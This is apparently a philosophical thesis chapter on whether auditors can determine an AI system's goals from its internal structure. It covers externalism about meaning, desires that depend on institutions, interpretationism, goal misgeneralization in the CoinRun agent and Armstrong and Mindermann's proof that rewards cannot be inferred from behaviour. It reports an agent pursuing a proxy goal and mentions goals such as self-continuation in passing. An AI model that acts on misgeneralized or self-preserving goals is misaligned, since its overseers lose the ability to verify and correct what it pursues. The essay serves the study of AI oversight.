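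Actual files usually come from other files. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network in Oslo that learns to recognise ducks, and a copy of it emailed to Austin. They leave open whether the copy's states are also about ducks, and think that people may have to decide many such questions as they get used to these systems. In this case, there is a good reason to say that the states are about ducks, because the copy's weights result from the training in Oslo. The random file has no such connection to the practice auctions.

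### How training might give an output its meaning

Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary system called SmartCredit. When Lucie applies for a mortgage, her bank feeds SmartCredit about 100,000 numbers that describe her finances and social media history. A network of ten layers, each with 128 units, processes them and produces a credit score of 550 out of 1,000. The bank rejects her application because the score is too low. Lucie wants to know what makes 550 an assessment of her credit. The bank can show her every calculation, but when she points to 13,483, a number that a unit in the middle of the network produced, nobody can tell her what it has to do with debt.

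A simple program for finding prime numbers divides 5,009 by each smaller number from 2 upwards, finds that none goes in exactly and prints that 5,009 is prime. The calculation explains what the output means, because being prime is having no such divisor. For systems like SmartCredit, Cappelen and Dever conclude that the explanation has to come largely from the environment and society, and that much interpretability research therefore starts in the wrong place. Twin Earth gives them a better argument for this than the difficulty of reading a network. That difficulty doesn't establish their conclusion by itself, since a meaning could be fixed inside the network and still be very hard to find.

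In Saul Kripke's theory of names, parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads from person to person. A stranger can then talk about Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a famous physicist. Each new user must intend to use the name for the same person as the user they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition and starts a new chain of uses.

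SmartCredit doesn't fit this account. It has never pointed to a risky borrower and introduced a name for the risk, and it doesn't intend to follow anyone else's usage. An evolutionary account doesn't fit it either. A person may see a snake as a snake because snakes endangered their ancestors, but SmartCredit has no such ancestors.

Cappelen and Dever think this shows a fault in the theories rather than in the machine. Philosophers developed these theories by studying humans, and mistook some human peculiarities for requirements of meaning. Aliens with very different bodies and senses could presumably communicate too. So the theories need to be more abstract, but a theory that required only "some relation to the environment" would tell us almost nothing.

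On their more abstract version of Kripke's theory, training fixes what an output refers to, as a naming ceremony fixes what a name refers to. Programmers label past borrowers as high or low risk, and a scoring function gives higher scores to outputs that match the labels. SmartCredit's output means "high risk" because training tied it to that property. With other data, the same initial network might have learned to classify people by their politics or their taste in films.

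Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers as high risk in a model's training data. It is then hard to say whether the model's output means "high risk", as the programmer intended, or "high risk or one of those three people", which is what the cases labelled high risk actually have in common.

The choice of scoring function may also matter. Let L be the probability that SmartCredit gives to a borrower's being high risk, and let A be 1 if the label is "high risk" and 0 if it isn't. Two common penalties for a single case are

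Brier penalty = (L − A)²

log-loss penalty = −[A log L + (1 − A) log(1 − L)]

For a borrower with the label "high risk", lowering L from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the Brier penalty from 0.980 to 0.998, an increase of less than 2 per cent. It raises the log-loss penalty, using logarithms to base 10, from 2 to 3, an increase of 50 per cent. Log loss therefore discourages confident mistakes much more strongly. Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit often makes such mistakes about bitcoin speculators. The property that best fits its output might then be high risk under the Brier score, but under log loss it might be the property of being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk borrower of some other sort.

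To choose between such interpretations, they propose adopting whichever theory of meaning would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. They adapt this from Timothy Williamson, whose principle concerns the knowledge of the person we are interpreting. What an output means may then depend on how many speculators apply for loans and on what the bank does with the scores. Two banks could run identical copies of SmartCredit and get outputs with different meanings because their lending policies differ.

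It may be tolerable for the meaning of a credit score to depend on which interpretation would give people the most knowledge, since the score exists to inform them. The same idea is much less plausible for goals, which Cappelen and Dever's SmartCredit example doesn't cover. Whether a trading system is aiming at a bank's failure surely doesn't depend on which answer would give its owners the most knowledge.

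A system's training score may explain why it has its goal without showing what the goal is. Suppose a bank's programmers first reward a system for spotting borrowers who will default, then for avoiding expensive defaults, and finally for whatever improves the bank's overall finances. It seems natural to say that the system now looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, but if a human adviser gave that answer, we would think he was holding something back. We would want to know which features of an application he looks for, and the bank's finances would only be his reason for looking for them.

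### Whether language models can borrow meaning

Programmers deliberately label SmartCredit's training data, but a language model learns mainly from text that people wrote for other reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's words refer to anything. This matters for goals because people give language agents their tasks in words, and the agents write their plans in words. If those words don't refer to anything, a plan that includes "get her arthritis treated" may not be about arthritis.

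Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model's words could refer to things in the world. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. It is the only sentence Luke has ever read about Peano, and it is false, because Gödel proved the result. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Unlike the ants, Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the sentence has received a string of letters with the same history, so its lack of contact with the world outside text isn't enough to show that its words refer to nothing.

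Mandelkern and Linzen argue that referring to someone can't require intending to pick out whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then be talking about Gödel. More plausibly, a speaker needs an implicit intention to use words as the community does, which children have long before they can explain it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have such intentions, and they don't claim to have proved that the models' words refer.

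A thought experiment about a man named Izzy is good evidence that isolation from the world needn't prevent reference. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by exchanging text on a screen. If he writes about Peano, most people would probably accept that he means Peano. But Izzy has a human brain and asks to be let out, so we can't tell from his case whether a system without human intentions could refer.

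Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their claim is about the model's words, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. The word "arthritis" on a hospital sign refers to arthritis, but the sign doesn't want anything. An agent's plan could likewise be about arthritis without the agent wanting anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even a language model's words don't refer, because meaning requires the right intentions and language models can't have them. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in a window for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes that she means a cricket bat, but most people would still judge that what she said was false. So her intention helps to determine what "bat" means here.

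On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita has one concept for the mammal and another for the sporting equipment, and she implicitly intends "bat" to mean the mammal because the first concept explains her use of the word. She needn't consciously think about language. Deference works similarly. Someone who learns Peano's name from a web page acquires a concept that later leads them to use the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that Kripke also required an intention to keep using a name as before, so Mandelkern and Linzen can't explain borrowed reference by history alone.

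Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model couldn't have implicit intentions of this kind. Their reasons include that a model processes text in fragments that often don't match words, that it represents "bat" by the same numbers whichever bat is meant, and that its training rewards it only for predicting the next fragment. The claim about "bat" is true only of the numbers the model starts with. Self-attention then updates them, so the activations for "bat" after a mention of caves can differ from those after a mention of cricket. These differences may not amount to two concepts, but on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an auditor could look for them and test whether they explain what the model writes.

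They also object to Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a name in an AI system can refer to the main source of the information the system received about its bearer. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source of a model's information under that name is a famous boxer, then a credit score the model gives another Muhammad would be about the boxer. The objection works best against a model that combines all the information it has received under one name. But SmartCredit receives a separate set of data for each applicant, so the main source of Lucie's data would normally be Lucie.

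Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most interesting argument is close to a Twin Earth case for networks. They imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns rather than to meaning. An externalist could accept the same scenario and conclude that the two models' words mean different things because they come from different communities. On either view, an auditor could not discover what the outputs mean from the weights and activations alone, because these would be the same in both models.

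She could at least test for deference. Suppose an agent's task is to arrange treatment for patients with arthritis, and its list includes people whose only complaint is a sore thigh. If she explains that arthritis affects only joints and the agent takes those patients off the list, that would suggest it defers as Burge's patient does. She would also have to give it a false correction, to check that it doesn't simply agree with whatever it hears.

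## Wanting money, a contract or a promotion: desires that need social institutions

A banknote is money only as long as people accept it in payment, whereas arthritis would inflame people's joints even if nobody had a word for it. Contracts likewise require law, and promotions require employers. Facts about all three are institutional facts, which hold only because people accept certain rules. A desire for money might therefore depend on society more deeply than a desire to have one's arthritis treated, since society determines both what the word "money" means and whether money exists.

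### Owing the grocer

Anscombe (1958), in *On Brute Facts*, asks what owing a grocer for potatoes consists in. The customer ordered them, and the grocer delivered them and sent a bill. The debt is nothing beyond these facts, but they amount to a debt only in a society with institutions such as buying and selling. "I owe the grocer" does not describe those institutions, any more than "I gave someone a shilling" describes the currency. The institutions must be in place for the sentence to state the kind of fact it does.

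Even in such a society, the same events don't always amount to a debt. If the order, the delivery and the bill are all part of an amateur film, the customer owes nothing, even if the grocer lets her keep the potatoes and she eats them. Anscombe holds that what ordinarily amounts to a sale is a sale unless a special context makes it something else. She denies that a purely interior intention makes the difference. Nobody could list all these contexts in advance, because we can always imagine a further one that would change how we understand the last.

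Anscombe also points out that such facts come in layers. Carting potatoes to a house and leaving them there is a "brute" fact compared with supplying someone with potatoes. The grocer would not have supplied them if he had arranged for a stranger to take them away soon afterwards. Supplying the potatoes is in turn brute compared with being owed money for them.

The philosopher John Searle describes the step from one layer to the next with the formula "X counts as Y in context C." For example, a piece of printed paper counts as money in a certain country, and handing over that money counts as paying a fine in a certain court. The lecture slides *Reason-based facts*, which cite both Anscombe and Searle, include losing a game of chess and being punishable under a law as further examples of such facts.

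The formula fits both copies of the bidding program well. A larger number in copy A's account counts as more money on the exchange, and the same number in copy B's account counts as more points in the game. Points depend on an institution too, although it is only a few rules that the game's designers made up. Copy B is in much the same position as the customer in the film.

### From having money to wanting it

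The discussion so far covers only what people have and owe. People can want things they don't have, so showing that *wanting* money depends on institutions takes a further argument. The best-known source for such an argument is Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, which claims that an intention is "embedded in its situation, in human customs and institutions". Nobody, it argues, could intend to play chess if the technique of the game did not exist.

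Chess is defined by all its rules, so someone who wants to play chess wants to play a game with those rules. But she doesn't run through them in her mind when she suggests a game. Wittgenstein says that the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the everyday practice of playing it connect her suggestion to the rules. He means more than a causal connection. Training explains how a walker came to go by signposts, but going by a signpost also requires a regular custom of using them. Its dependence on the custom is constitutive, just as a bite is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it.

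Wittgenstein considers the objection that two people could play chess in a world with no other games, or at least begin a game and then be interrupted. He replies by asking how the rules would be present in their minds. This answer is incomplete, because the players may have memorised the rules. His discussion of rules suggests a better one. Any course of action can be made to fit a memorised formula under some interpretation, and thinking that one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. So the players need some standard of correctness beyond the words in their heads. Philosophers still disagree about whether only a community could provide it. Wittgenstein himself grants that if we saw two members of a tribe without games making the moves at a chessboard, we would say that they were playing chess. He is more doubtful when he imagines them performing the same game translated into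 yells and stamping.

Sorgiovanni develops Wittgenstein's ideas into an argument for social externalism that is structured like Burge's argument about arthritis. Burge also applied his argument to an institution, using the example of a client who thinks a contract has to be in writing. Suppose she tells her lawyer that she wants a contract with a certain builder, and mentions that he agreed to her terms over the phone. The lawyer replies that she probably has one already. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*, contracts typically arise when one party shows that they are willing to enter a bargain and the other shows assent to its terms. The client is surprised, but accepts that she already had what she wanted.

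An internal duplicate of her might live in a community where the law and the dictionaries count only written agreements as "contracts". The duplicate tells her lawyer the same thing in the same words, but she doesn't yet have what she wants. As with arthritis, the difference comes from the communities the two women defer to. But a community's law can make a phone call a contract, whereas doctors can't give anyone arthritis by redefining the word.

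None of these philosophers applied the whole argument to AI systems, but their work supplies the parts:

1. Money, contracts and promotions exist only where people accept certain rules.
2. To want money is to want something with the status of money, and not just paper or a larger number.
3. A system can want something with that status only if it has the right relation to a practice that confers it.
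4. Two systems could have all the same intrinsic properties while only one of them had that relation.
5. So two systems could have all the same intrinsic properties while only one of them wanted money.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about the right relation. Without that premise, it follows only that nobody could *get* money in a world without the institution. This doesn't rule out wanting money, since people often want things they can't get.

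### Wizards and old banknotes

A child can want to be a wizard although there have never been any wizards, so wanting a thing doesn't generally require that it exist. A critic may say the same about institutions, and argue that a system could represent tokens that everyone accepts in payment, and want some, in a world where nobody has ever used money. Something like this may have happened, since whoever first proposed using money presumably wanted it to exist.

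The usual reply is that an inventor of money would already have been familiar with swapping, counting and owing. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about games. He says he can invent a game that nobody ever plays, but doubts that anyone could have done so if mankind had never played any games. The reply seems plausible, but it concedes that a desire for money doesn't require money to exist, only enough other practices to build the idea from. And even a clever hermit might be able to work out the idea of a rule that people follow because others do.

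Suppose a government abolishes its currency at midnight without replacing it. A miser who is asleep at the time still wants money when he wakes up, because a decision he doesn't know about can't remove his desire. A clerk whose firm went bankrupt this morning may still want a promotion there, although she can no longer get one. These desires therefore depend on the miser's and the clerk's past dealings with money and jobs, not on current membership of an institution.

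Other desires need no institution. A shivering baby wants warmth and a thirsty dog wants water, whatever the laws and customs around them. These aren't counterexamples to the argument from institutions, which concerns only desires for things like money, but they show how limited it is. The limit matters for safety because staying switched on and killing people, unlike making a bank fail or controlling a company, don't depend on institutions. The argument therefore gives an auditor no reason to doubt that she could read those first two goals from a system's weights, though she may have other reasons.

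The premise must be weaker to fit these cases: a system can want money only if it has a history with money, or with other practices from which it could have formed the idea of money.

### What the two bidding programs want

The miser's case suggests that present surroundings don't settle whether an agent wants money. A's bidding on a real exchange may therefore not be enough to show that A wants money while B wants points. A and B share a training history, in which credits were just a score. If that history were enough to make A want money, it would be enough for B too. B would then be like a man who wants money but whose employer has tricked him into working for toy banknotes. If that history isn't enough, neither program wants money.

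Anscombe's account supports the claim that A pays for its lots and B doesn't, because the exchange makes what A does a payment, just as the institution of buying and selling turns a delivery of potatoes into a sale. But paying money isn't the same as wanting it, so the account doesn't show that the exchange gives A's goal its object. Wittgenstein remarks that someone at an empty loom isn't weaving, even if they go through the motions. B is like that person, while A is like someone whose loom has thread in it. Still, a power loom weaves cloth without wanting any, and A could likewise pay money without wanting it.

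The film also differs from the case of the two programs. A real customer expects to pay the bill and would complain if the potatoes never came, but the actor has no such expectations. So the two people probably differ in their dispositions as well as their surroundings. Programs A and B have all the same dispositions, which makes it harder to say that they want different things.

The behaviorist sense of "want" supports the same conclusion. The forum post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* illustrates this sense with a blender that spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, loads itself with apples and plugs itself in. We might start to say that this blender has the goal of blending apples. We can likewise vary A's situation to see which outcome the program keeps bringing about, and B's game is one of the variations. The program gains credits in every variation but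 makes money in only some, so credits are a better candidate for what it wants.

A critic of the institutional argument can go further and say that A and B always wanted the same thing, and that only our descriptions of it differ. Burge's *Other Bodies* gives a similar case. Alfred correctly believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If someone had swapped it for an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside, he would have believed the same of that one, and been wrong. Although Burge is an externalist, he thinks that Alfred's mental state has the same nature in both cases and that Alfred just applies it to different apples. Perhaps A and B likewise share the goal that *this account* should grow, and their accounts just happen to hold different things. "A wants money" would then be true only in the sense in which Oedipus wanted to marry his mother, which is that he wanted to marry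 a particular woman and she was in fact his mother.

Burge does not think all cases are like this. He holds that when people on Earth and Twin Earth hope for "water", the contents of their hopes differ, because "water" isn't a word like "this" or "here", whose reference changes with the context. The same reply seems right for people who want money. They can think about money in general, including other people's money and money that nobody has earned yet. But the bidding program receives three numbers and produces one. It has no way to represent money that isn't in its own account, so nothing in it represents more than "this number". So the critic is right about A and B. If they have a goal, it is the same one, and the institutions affect only what A and B bring about by achieving it.

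A more complex case is a language agent that handles a company's purchases, with instructions to save money. One copy works for a real company and another works in a simulation it can't distinguish from reality. Both come from a model that learned from text by people who use money, so if either wants to save money, both plausibly do. The copy in the simulation is like the man with the toy banknotes. The copies' wants would probably differ only if their training came from communities with different institutions. An auditor should therefore care more about where a model's training data came from than about where the model is running now.

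### Degrees of wanting, and prices

The claim that some of the things people want are institutional is fairly modest. A stronger claim is that wanting itself is partly an economic notion. A natural way to measure how much someone wants a thing is by what they would give up to get it. This appears to involve options, ownership, prices and exchange. If it does, even a desire for warmth might depend on social arrangements.

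Some writing on AI and on motivation comes close to this idea. *Human wanting*, a LessWrong essay on AI alignment, suggests that when a human deeply wants X, X has a good chance of happening, and that if it doesn't, the reason is that X is difficult or "costly" in some sense. Adrian Piper's *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* links the habit of explaining behaviour by individual desires to an economic picture of people as pursuing gratification and advantage. Piper sees both as expressions of social and political institutions that value the freedom to satisfy one's desires.

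Economists have a precise version of the idea. The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, works out what people prefer from what they choose when they could have chosen something else. A person's willingness to pay for a thing is the highest price at which they would still buy it. To see how the two are related, suppose that Nora, who wanted tea, is in a café with £5. She will buy exactly one drink, and tea costs £3. Write v for her willingness to pay for each drink and p for the price of coffee. If she can afford both and buys whichever gives her more value for her money, then buying tea shows that

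v(tea) − 3 ≥ v(coffee) − p, and so v(tea) − v(coffee) ≥ 3 − p.

What we can learn from her choice depends on p:

| Price of coffee | What buying tea for £3 shows |
|---|---|
| £2 | Tea is worth at least £1 more to her than coffee |
| £3 | Tea is worth at least as much to her as coffee |
| £4 | Coffee may be worth up to £1 more to her than tea |
| £6 | Nothing about coffee, because she can't afford it |

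Nora buys tea each time, but when coffee costs £4, she may do so even though she likes coffee better. If the café runs out of coffee, she can't choose between the two, so her buying tea isn't evidence of which she prefers. An observer who saw only Nora and her cup of tea couldn't tell which preference, if any, she had revealed.

A change in price can alter what Nora buys, and what we can infer from it, without changing her preferences. Suppose coffee is worth £4.50 to her, tea is worth £4, and tea costs £3. When coffee costs £4, she will buy tea, since she gains £1 from the tea and would gain only 50p from the coffee. When coffee costs £3, the same preferences lead her to buy coffee and gain £1.50.

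Defenders of the stronger claim could point out that these values are in pounds, and that pounds depend on social institutions. They would be partly right, because the amount Nora would pay or accept for tea depends on her wealth and on whether she already owns the tea, as well as on how much she wants it. If she had only £2, she couldn't pay £3 for tea however much she wanted it. If the tea were already hers, she might refuse to sell it for £4, even though she wouldn't have paid more than that to get it.

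Still, desires can vary in strength without anyone owning or exchanging anything. A hungry dog will cross hot sand to reach food but won't swim a cold river for it until it gets hungrier. Someone who wants to be warm moves closer to the fire until the smoke stings. Both the dog and the person have options and give things up, but they pay a price only in a loose sense.

Other desires are strong even though we can't measure them by choices or payments. The child who wants to be a wizard may want this more than anything she could buy, but she never gets to choose it and so never reveals the preference. The miser's willingness to pay can also rise without his desire getting stronger. Once he hears that the currency is gone, he would give every banknote he owns for a loaf of bread, because the notes are now worthless to him, even if he is no hungrier than he was the day before.

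The toy version of the bidding program, which has a single unit, helps to separate the strength of a desire from the currency in which we measure it. The unit's weight is 0.8, so the program stops bidding on a lot worth 500 when the standing bid reaches 400. An auditor can work out from the weights that the limit is 400 credits for both copies, without knowing anything about the exchange or the game. But she can't tell from the weights that A's credits are money.

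Piper reports field research among the Tabwa, an African people, and concludes that they don't seem to have our concept of a desire. When observers asked what someone "wants", the Tabwa typically answered with elaborate descriptions of what normally happens in such circumstances, and they found further questions incomprehensible. Translation may have been part of the difficulty. Even if Piper is right, people can have desires without having the concept of desire, just as their blood circulated before anyone knew it did, and the Tabwa presumably get thirsty. Their lack of the concept would matter more if interpretationists were right that having a desire is nothing more than being best interpreted as having it.

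The forum post *Social agency* describes society's influence on how people acquire long-term goals. It suggests that what looks like long-term planning is really a set of socially learned patterns, as when teenagers near the end of high school start to think about which college to go to. This could well be true, but it is a claim about what causes people's desires. A teenager who wants to go to college only because her friends do may still want it very much, and how she came to want it doesn't show that her wanting consists in anything outside her.

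Piper also argues against the assumption that there is a desire behind every action. If people desire the end of whatever they do by definition, the desire becomes a "theoretical construct", which they may fail to find however carefully they examine their motives. The same objection applies to revealed preference. If "Nora prefers tea" means only that she chooses tea when she could have had coffee, her preference can't explain why she chooses it. An auditor who watches A bid up to 400 credits and reports that it prefers the lot to 399 credits has only restated how it bids. To explain the bidding, she would have to find what produces it.

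## Whether internal structure can decide between goals that fit the same behaviour

A woman who takes an umbrella out on a dry morning may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect strong sun and want shade. Her behaviour is evidence about her beliefs and desires only in combination, so an observer can be wrong about both and still explain what she does. An auditor who watches an AI system has the same problem and may hope to solve it by examining the system's internal structure. Whether this could work depends partly on what makes an account of someone's desires correct.

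### Solving for Karl

"Radical interpretation" is the philosophical term for working out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of it in advance. Donald Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) limits the interpreter to evidence available to someone who doesn't understand the speaker's language. That evidence can't include detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes together. Davidson thought this was possible only if the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right.

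Several interpretations may then fit equally well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, this means there is never a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes. This did not alarm Davidson, who compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts. On this view, there is a real pattern in what a person says and does, but the interpreter has some choice in how to describe it.

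Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, gives the interpreter much more information. She knows all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, and has to "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. One principle she uses is charity, which means supposing that Karl believes and wants what we would in his place. Another is that his beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour. Lewis uses the interpreter only to dramatise the question of how physical facts determine mental ones, so Karl has his desires whether or not anyone interprets him.

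Facts about Karl's brain matter less to interpreting him than one might expect. Lewis's interpreter begins with Karl's behaviour and the evidence he has encountered during his life, and she could learn about both without examining his brain. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also concedes that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way". That approach would have been right if Karl were a unique being, but he isn't, so facts about other people may bear on what he wants.

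Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires as long as we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as having them. He regards this as an objective matter, although only someone who tries making such predictions can see the pattern that makes them work. On this view, two systems that would behave alike in all circumstances have the same desires, whatever is inside them.

An ideal interpreter would presumably treat two cases differently only if they differed physically, so desires are not arbitrary. But the difference could be in the systems' surroundings. An interpretationist can therefore hold that physical facts fix what a system wants while denying that its internal structure does.

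### The coin or the right-hand end

In one experiment, an AI system's behaviour in training fitted two different goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, but in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent aiming for the coin would have played just like one aiming for the end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end.

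Counting how often the agent got the coin would have been a poor way to find out whether it wanted the coin. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin, and after passing it, the agent kept moving to the right.

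Observing more behaviour can distinguish even quite similar goals. The agent may have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there. Varied training can also prevent much of the ambiguity. The agent became much better at pursuing the coin when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later pursued them wherever they were.

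These tests work only if we assume that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, someone could insist that the original agent wanted coins all along, but always looked for them at the right-hand end because it had found them there before. This explanation fits every game the agent played, including those where it missed the coin.

Langosco and colleagues make the assumption explicit in their formal definition. One popular version of it, for a reward R and a series of moves τ, is

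P(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ))

An agent is more likely to make a series of moves the more reward those moves earn under its goal, so walking past coins is strong evidence that it doesn't want them. Inferring a goal with this formula also requires deciding how likely each goal was before the behaviour was observed, which the researchers admit is generally hard.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Without some such assumption, even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not reveal what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which is about how AI systems might learn what people want by watching them. The same mathematics applies when people watch AI systems.

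The proof uses three notions. A policy π lists what the agent does in every possible state. A reward R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, to represent what the agent wants. A planner p turns a reward into a policy, and it includes all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward together fit the agent's behaviour if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, π, so she would learn nothing from watching the agent for longer. Yet any reward fits π if we pair it with a planner that produces π whatever reward it is given. In CoinRun, for example, a reward for collecting coins fits the agent's behaviour if we pair it with a planner that always goes right.

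Three pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. In the first, the planner is indifferent to rewards. It produces π for every R, so in particular

p_π(0) = π

where 0 is a reward that treats all actions alike. If this were the right account of the bidding program, the program would want nothing and bid as it does anyway.

Another pair uses a greedy planner, p_g, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Let R_π be 1 for the action that the agent actually takes in a state and 0 for every other action. The greedy planner then always chooses what the agent actually does, so

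p_g(R_π) = π

On this account, the program is perfectly rational, but all it wants is to do whatever it does.

The last pair reverses both signs. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that responds to a reward as p would respond to its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p_g(−R_π) = p_g(−(−R_π)) = p_g(R_π) = π

Now the program hates what it does and always chooses the worst option. All three pairs fit what the toy bidding program does when a lot is worth 500 and the standing bid is 300, which is to raise the bid:

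| Planner | Reward for raising | Reward for dropping out | Why the program raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | It would raise whatever the rewards were |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Raising has the higher reward |
| Reversed greedy | −1 | 0 | Raising has the lower reward |

A sensible account of an agent's goals can also have its signs reversed and still fit the same behaviour. Suppose a doctor's behaviour fits the account that she wants her patients to recover and is fairly good at helping them. The behaviour fits just as well if she wants them to stay ill and is very bad at keeping them ill.

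### Why simplicity doesn't help

A scientist who has two theories that fit the data usually prefers the simpler one, and the degenerate pairs look like the kind of theory that this preference should exclude. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can work out the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it with another short instruction. If c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of these instructions, then

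K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂

and so K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂.

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest. A degenerate pair is therefore never much more complex than the best alternative.

A sensible account of a person is probably much more complex, because it has to describe how irrational the person is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how strong such effects are. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture. But even if it is wrong, reversing the signs of a sensible account adds very little to its length, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the doctor wants her patients to recover.

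The result's weakest point is its measure of complexity, which depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is just the symbol "0" and every other account is enormously long. The result assumes a reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". However, to design a language that favours the sensible account, someone would already need to know which account is sensible.

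People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Charity serves the same purpose in Lewis's method. But these assumptions also vary somewhat. A comparison of American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour found systematic differences, so a description of what someone wants may partly reflect the describer's culture.

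### A table and a search

The theorem is about an observer who knows everything an agent would do but nothing about how it does it. An auditor of an AI system can know both. A thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981 suggests that knowing how matters. Block imagined programmers storing in a machine every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the conversation so far and prints its next line. The machine could talk as well as a person for an hour, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

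Two programs could play the video game CoinRun in different ways. One uses a table that lists which button to press for every possible screen. The other works out where each series of button presses would lead, scores each outcome by how far right the character gets, and chooses the series with the highest score. If both programs press the same buttons on every screen, then on Dennett's view they have the same goal, because the same predictions work for both.

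An auditor who looked inside the search program could find the few lines that score outcomes and replace them with lines that give points for the coin. The program would then pursue coins on every level. The table has no single part she could change to get the same result. She would have to rewrite an enormous number of entries and work out the right button for each one herself.

This lets the auditor rule out some of the goals that fit the behaviour. If the search program's planner were indifferent to rewards, replacing the scores would change nothing, so she can reject that account. She can also reject the account on which the program wants only to do whatever it does, because the scores are for outcomes rather than button presses and the program looks many moves ahead.

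She can't use the same method to decide whether the signs are reversed. Write R′ for any new scores that she puts in. By the definition of a reversed planner,

−p(−R′) = p(R′)

So whether we say the program seeks what it wants or seeks what it hates, we predict the same result for every replacement she could make. If wanting something involves being disposed to bring it about, as action-based theories of desire hold, then a system that always pursues an outcome doesn't hate it. This seems a good enough reason to dismiss the second account, but it comes from the concept of desire and not from the program.

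The reversed signs are harmless to an auditor who only needs to predict what the program will do, but they matter more to someone trying to give an agent what it wants. For example, an assistant that mistook the doctor's wishes for their opposite would try to keep her patients ill.

The table may not trouble an interpretationist much, because nobody could build it. A screen of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values from 0 to 255 for each pixel, can show about 10^29,592 different images. Any program that plays well on levels it has never seen must use regularities in the game, so it can't be just a list. But it needn't contain a separate set of scores either, and a trained network has no labels to show where the scores would be.

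### Which part is the reward

A critic can object that even in the search program, the auditor was already interpreting when they called the scores "the reward" and the rest "the planner". Suppose a chess program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, giving a very high score for checkmate and smaller scores for keeping its pieces. Its goals may include both checkmate and keeping pieces. Or checkmate may be its only goal, and counting pieces is a shortcut for judging positions from which its search can't reach the end of the game.

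These two accounts describe the same code and predict the same moves, and changing the code doesn't show which is right. If the auditor doubles the score for a queen, the program will give up more to protect its queens. On the first account she has changed what it wants, and on the second she has made it worse at getting what it wants. The programmers might be able to tell her which they had in mind, but that would be evidence from outside the program.

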